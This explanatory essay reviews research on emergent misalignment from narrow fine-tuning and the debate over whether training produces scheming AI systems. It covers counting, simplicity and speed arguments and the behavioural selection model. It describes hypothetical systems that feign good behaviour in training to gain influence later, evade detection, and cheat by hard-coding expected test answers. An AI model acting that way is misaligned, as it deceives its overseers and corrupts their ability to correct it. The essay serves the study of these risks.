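In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Other researchers found the same effect, called emergent misalignment, after training on bad medical or financial advice. A model that gives bad advice only about medicine and one that gives bad advice about everything can produce the same answers to medical questions, so both can fit the medical training data.

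Soligo, Turner, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked why models learn the general solution when the narrow one would do. To obtain a narrow solution, they added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside the training domain. The combined loss has the form

$$L_{\text{harmful}}(\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb E_{x}\,D(p_\theta,p_0),$$

where $p_0$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to possible answers, and the average is over prompts $x$ from other domains. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. With this penalty, models learned to give bad advice in one domain while behaving normally elsewhere, so the narrow solution exists and training can reach it.

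The researchers compared the two solutions on efficiency and stability. They measured efficiency by how low the training loss was for a given size of change to the model, and stability by how little the loss rose when they randomly perturbed that change. The general solution did better on both. When the researchers continued training from the narrow solution without the penalty, the model moved back towards general misalignment.

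A model with two weights shows how this could happen. Let a prompt's score $s$ measure how strongly the model leans towards a harmful answer, with

$$s=3g+md.$$

The weight $g$ acts on a feature present in every prompt, and $d$ acts on a feature present only in medical prompts, so $m$ is 1 for medical prompts and 0 for all others. The factor of 3 on $g$ represents a strong general feature left by pretraining. Either $g=2$ alone or $d=6$ alone gives a score of 6 on medical prompts. The general solution is more efficient because it needs only a third as much change in the weights. This smaller change can also make it look more stable. If the random disturbance is a tenth of the size of the change, it is three times as large for the narrow solution, so the measurements of efficiency and stability may not be independent evidence.

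If training uses only medical prompts and starts with $g$ and $d$ at zero, each step changes $g$ three times as much as $d$. The score on medical prompts therefore reaches 6 at $g=1.8$ and $d=0.6$, where the score on every other prompt is 5.4. Now suppose a penalty has produced the narrow solution, $g=0$ and $d=6$, and the experimenter removes the penalty. Language-model training usually keeps rewarding higher confidence, so the score on medical prompts continues to rise. By the time it reaches 7, the score on all other prompts has risen from 0 to 0.9. If the narrow solution already had the lowest possible loss, removing the penalty would change nothing unless something else, such as weight decay, moved the weights.

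The general solution fitted the training data better for its size, so the solutions actually compared did not have exactly equal loss. Part of the preference for the general solution may therefore be ordinary selection for lower loss. But the loss includes only answers within the training domain, so it does not directly reward harmful answers elsewhere.

### Searching for a better-behaved solution

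The penalty changes the goal of training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) kept the goal the same and looked for alternative solutions by varying only how the step size changed during training. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice. Some runs lowered the step size smoothly, some restarted it at intervals, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. Another language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers for alignment from 0 to 100.

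The researchers looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, the largest alignment advantage in these pairs was 1.5 points. On only 24 of the questions it was 14.4 points, so a small test could easily have suggested a better solution where none existed. Across the schedules, lower training loss correlated with worse alignment (0.84 on the full set).

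This suggests that changing the schedule is not enough to reach the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues note that the runs might still have reached different minima that all produce emergent misalignment. The runs also lasted only about 300 steps and trained small added matrices instead of all the model's weights.

The study also helps explain why the learned behaviour spreads to unrelated prompts. The researchers recorded how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on the training prompts, and found that combinations of these changes could closely reproduce the changes on unrelated prompts. Prompts whose original activity overlapped more with that of the training prompts also tended to change more like them. This agrees with the two-weight model, where training on medical prompts changes a weight that every prompt uses.

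However, some broad misalignment may come from forgetting. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused more misalignment, but the highest-rated ones caused some too. Good chemistry answers don't teach a model to give harmful advice, so this training may have partly erased the model's earlier safety training. Researchers who compare narrow and general solutions need a control of this kind, or they may mistake lost safety training for a learned general solution.

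### How general the general solution is

Even a generally misaligned model gives many harmless answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, fine-tuned separately on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, using 168 prompts from outside those domains. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. All three also shifted their preferences by nearly the same average amount towards a fixed set of misaligned answers, which the medical model had written. This similarity is consistent with a shared mechanism, but models with different mechanisms could show it too, and the validation set contained only ten pairs.

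The effect can be more complete in a reward model, a network that scores answers to help train other models. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one domain was enough to invert a reward model's preferences in seven others. The paper traces this to two changes inside the network. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of preferences, harmful or not, brought the representations of sound and harmful answers closer together. Only harmful data then moved the representations of harmful answers to the side that receives a positive score.

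Fine-tuning on insecure code often fails to produce general misalignment, however. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compared it with fine-tuning on secure code in 12 open models, 11 of which had two runs with different random seeds. Insecure code clearly worsened alignment in both runs for only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. The paper classes three more as inconsistent and six as showing no effect. Some of the inconsistency comes from the cut-off for statistical significance, since both runs of Llama-3.1-70B showed worse alignment after training on insecure code but one just missed the cut-off ($p$ = 0.051). Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed in opposite directions in its two runs. These results limit the claim that models easily reach the general solution, at least for insecure code, which may have a weaker effect than harmful advice.

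A little retraining can also move a model away from the general solution. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a small number of correct answers suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, even when the answers came from a different domain. The two-weight model would predict this, because good answers about another subject lower the weight $g$ that all prompts share, which also reduces harmful answers about medicine. The paper warns that other kinds of misalignment may not respond to such light retraining.

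### Motives that would look the same in training

A narrowly misaligned model and a generally misaligned one are easy to tell apart, because an experimenter can ask them about other subjects. The dispute over scheming concerns a harder case, a system that would perform well in training only to gain influence later for some other goal. If it could recognize tests, it would pass them too, so its behaviour would match that of a system that aimed to do the task.

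In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued for expecting such systems. He compared three types of system that understand what their trainers want and perform perfectly in training. The first has the trainers' goal as its own. The second has a goal such as "do whatever these people want" and works out the details from its knowledge of the world. The third has an unrelated long-term goal and cooperates because it expects cooperation to help it later. Hubinger's best guess is that training favours the third type by default. Since the argument assumes equal performance, something other than performance must determine which type training favours.

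### Counting goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave two versions of the counting argument in a 2023 report. In the strict version, far more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest good performance, so we should expect training to produce a schemer. In the weaker "hazy" version, there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason to think that training avoids it. The May 2026 essay *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely.

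Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove neural networks cannot learn. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. Among all the functions that fit the 992 examples, only one in 19,999 gives the right answer to any particular new problem. If training picked such a function at random, the network would almost always be wrong on new problems, but networks do generalize. The essay also describes networks that other researchers trained to do badly on new images. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly and lay close in parameter space to networks that did well on new images, yet ordinary training did not produce them.

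The reply is decisive against counting functions as if each were equally likely. It is weaker against counting by volume, because one function can occupy far more of parameter space than another. Mingard and colleagues found that an approximation to this volume predicted fairly well which functions SGD learned. A defender of the counting argument can therefore accept the addition example and still claim that schemers occupy more volume, but then has to estimate that volume.

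A calculation shows how little the number of possible goals may matter. Suppose that a network stores its goal in 30 bits, and that each of the $2^{30}$ possible settings gives a different long-term goal for which scheming would pay. Any one of these goals takes up only $2^{-30}$ of the available space, so the number of goals and the cost of specifying each one cancel exactly. What remains is the number of bits $r$ needed to make the system pursue its goal over the long term and cooperate for that reason. If the intended goal takes $k$ bits and everything else about the systems is the same, the odds in favour of schemers are

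$$2^{\,k-r}\text{ to }1.$$

For $k=50$, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of schemers if $r=40$ and about 1,000 to 1 against if $r=60$. Nobody has measured $k$ or $r$ for a real network. Hubinger also leaves the size of the gap open, and notes that a gap of 10 bits would be much easier to overcome than one of 10,000.

Ordinary generalization is also weaker evidence against scheming than Belrose and Pope suggest. A network that has only memorized its examples does badly on new data, but a capable schemer would do well. Good results on new data can therefore show that training favours systems with useful abilities, but not why those systems use them. Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1% or less. A flaw in the counting argument is not enough to support so low a figure, which also needs positive evidence about what training favours. They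 offer some, but do not derive the figure from it. For example, networks tend to learn functions that change little when the input changes slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that it was no longer being watched.

They also question whether a network stores a goal separately from the rest of its workings. On their view, talk of goals summarizes behaviour, and a network may have only a collection of habits that different situations trigger. If so, there is no goal slot with $2^{30}$ settings to count. This is a good objection to the calculation's assumptions, but the underlying question remains, because two collections of habits can agree in training and lead to very different behaviour later.

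### Simplicity

A system that needs fewer bits leaves more of them free to vary, so there are more versions of it. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out, this means the calculation with bits is already a simplicity argument. In his own simplicity argument, Hubinger divides a system into its knowledge of the world, its method of planning and its goal. The three types need the same knowledge and planning ability, so only the goal differs in complexity. The intended goal may be very complicated, whereas a schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one.

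One objection is that a schemer must also find out what its trainers want and act on it, so it needs some link to its knowledge of what they want. Hubinger answers that it can work this out while running, with the same planning it uses for everything else, so the weights need not store the link. Whether this saves space depends on how the network implements planning. A planner that can serve any goal may itself take up a lot of space, and Belrose and Pope argue that training usually favours mechanisms specialized for the task.

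Carlsmith writes in *Simplicity arguments for scheming* that discussions of the topic are often vague about what "simplicity" means and how SGD selects for it. Hubinger uses the word to mean the length of the code needed to write the algorithm that the weights implement. But code length depends on the language it is written in, much as the effect of noise depends on the parametrization. A language model trained on human text may already represent helpfulness. If fine-tuning can select that representation with 5 bits instead of spelling it out with 50, the odds in the calculation shift by a factor of $2^{45}$, or about 35 trillion, in favour of the intended goal.

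The fine-tuning experiments give mixed support to the idea that training favours simple solutions. "Give bad advice" is a shorter instruction than "give bad advice about medicine only", and models often learn the general solution. But Soligo and colleagues explain this by what is efficient and stable for a particular pretrained network, which is more informative than the length of an English sentence. Some of McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT learned to use syntax, although ignoring word order seems simpler. A fixed preference for simplicity cannot explain why copies trained on the same data learned different methods.

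### Speed

Hubinger expects schemers to do worse only on speed. A system that wants to do the task can simply do it, while a schemer first has to work out that doing the task serves its other goal. If it also tries to undermine its trainers during training, it has to do further work to avoid detection.

This matters only if training penalizes extra computation. In an ordinary neural network, an input passes through the same layers whichever mechanism the weights implement, so a few extra steps of reasoning add no computation as long as they fit within those layers. They could still use capacity that would otherwise improve performance, in which case the schemer's loss would be higher rather than equal.

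When a model writes out its reasoning, a penalty on length directly disadvantages a schemer that needs extra words. Suppose that reinforcement learning, which trains a model on scores for its own answers, subtracts 0.0001 from the score for each word. A schemer that needs 50 extra words then loses 0.005. Reinforcement learning often also includes a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. If this penalty has strength $\beta$, the ideal result of training weights the original probability of each response by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. The longer response then becomes about 10% less likely relative to the shorter one for $\beta=0.05$, and about 150 times less likely for $\beta=0.001$. So even a tiny length penalty can matter, but only if the extra reasoning appears in the text rather than inside the model's layers.

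Hubinger doubts that developers could rely on a preference for speed, because it would make models worse. The talk's evidence comes from translation models of different sizes, in which the smallest models able to fit the training data did worst on new data. This evidence is indirect, because a network barely large enough for its data differs in many ways from a large network that happens to solve a problem in few steps. Hubinger also suggests that penalizing average reasoning length might prevent scheming on easy inputs, where a direct answer is shorter, but not on hard ones that need long reasoning anyway.

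### The order of learning

The other part of Hubinger's case depends on which type training reaches first, not on a comparison of finished systems. Early in training, a system learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. In one experiment, an agent in a video game learned to run to the right because the coin it was supposed to collect was always at the right-hand end. Improving such a substitute until it matches the intended goal would take many small steps, each with less benefit than the last. Meanwhile, the system learns how the world works and eventually how its own training works.

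Hubinger argues that, at that point, training can improve performance at once by turning the rough goal into a long-term one. A system with a long-term goal will use everything it knows about its training to obtain a high score, since that protects its chance of pursuing the goal later. Afterwards the score no longer depends on what the goal is, so training does not correct it. If the system had learned the intended goal before it understood its training, this change would bring no improvement and the intended goal would remain.

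This argument relies on accessibility, and experiments show that accessibility can decide between mechanisms. Gatmiry and colleagues found that small changes to the starting weights decided which sorting algorithm their networks learned. Hubinger cites the BERT copies as evidence that the path of training matters, and work by Mingard and colleagues as evidence that it mostly does not. The two findings are compatible because the odds of each outcome over many runs can be predictable even if chance decides the outcome of each run.

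Neither finding shows that the path to scheming is short. Changing a short-term goal into a long-term one might require planning machinery that the system does not yet have, although the argument assumes that the change is small. Hubinger allows that regularization, such as weight decay, could change the goal even if the scores were tied. Gradient noise could also change it if a path of equal loss led to another mechanism.

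Adding training examples on which the mechanisms behave differently is a more reliable remedy than waiting for a tie-breaker. In the video game, moving the coin in a few percent of the training episodes was enough to make agents learn to collect it. Running to the right no longer earned the same score in those episodes, so ordinary selection could remove that behaviour. Developers can do the same for any two mechanisms if they can find such examples. For scheming, this would mean setting up a convincing fake opportunity to misbehave. Hubinger expects this to expose some early schemers, but fears that retraining them would mainly teach them to be more cautious.

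### The behavioural selection model

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in 2025 as a more general way to compare motives. They compare patterns of thought by whether the resulting actions cause training to keep those patterns. Both a schemer and a system that wants a high score do well by this test. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds the "kludge", a collection of narrower aims that happen to fit the training tasks, such as pleasing the user or making a program pass its tests by writing in the expected answers. All three would cheat whenever cheating raised the score.

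The model alone does not rank motives that lead to the same behaviour. As in the replicator equation, types with equal fitness keep their relative shares. Suppose a system begins with a 90% tendency to act on honest motives, 9% on a kludge and 1% on scheming, and that honest motives score 1% less per round because they rule out cheating. If every round of training multiplies each share by its score, then after 1,000 rounds honest motives have about 0.04%, the kludge about 90% and scheming about 10%. Selection has removed the honest motives because they led to different behaviour. The ratio of the kludge to scheming is still nine to one, and it depends only on whatever set the starting shares.

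The example also shows that flawed scoring may do more harm than any tie-breaker. If cheating raises the score, a schemer outscores an honest system, and training selects against honesty. Preventing this requires better scoring, however the remaining motives compare in volume, simplicity or speed.

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the model leaves out an AI system's reflection on its own motives, which may be the main influence on them. The essay also says that motives will probably change after training, as AI systems gain longer memories and more ways to communicate with one another. If so, even a correct account of what training favours would predict only the motives a system has when it is first put to use.
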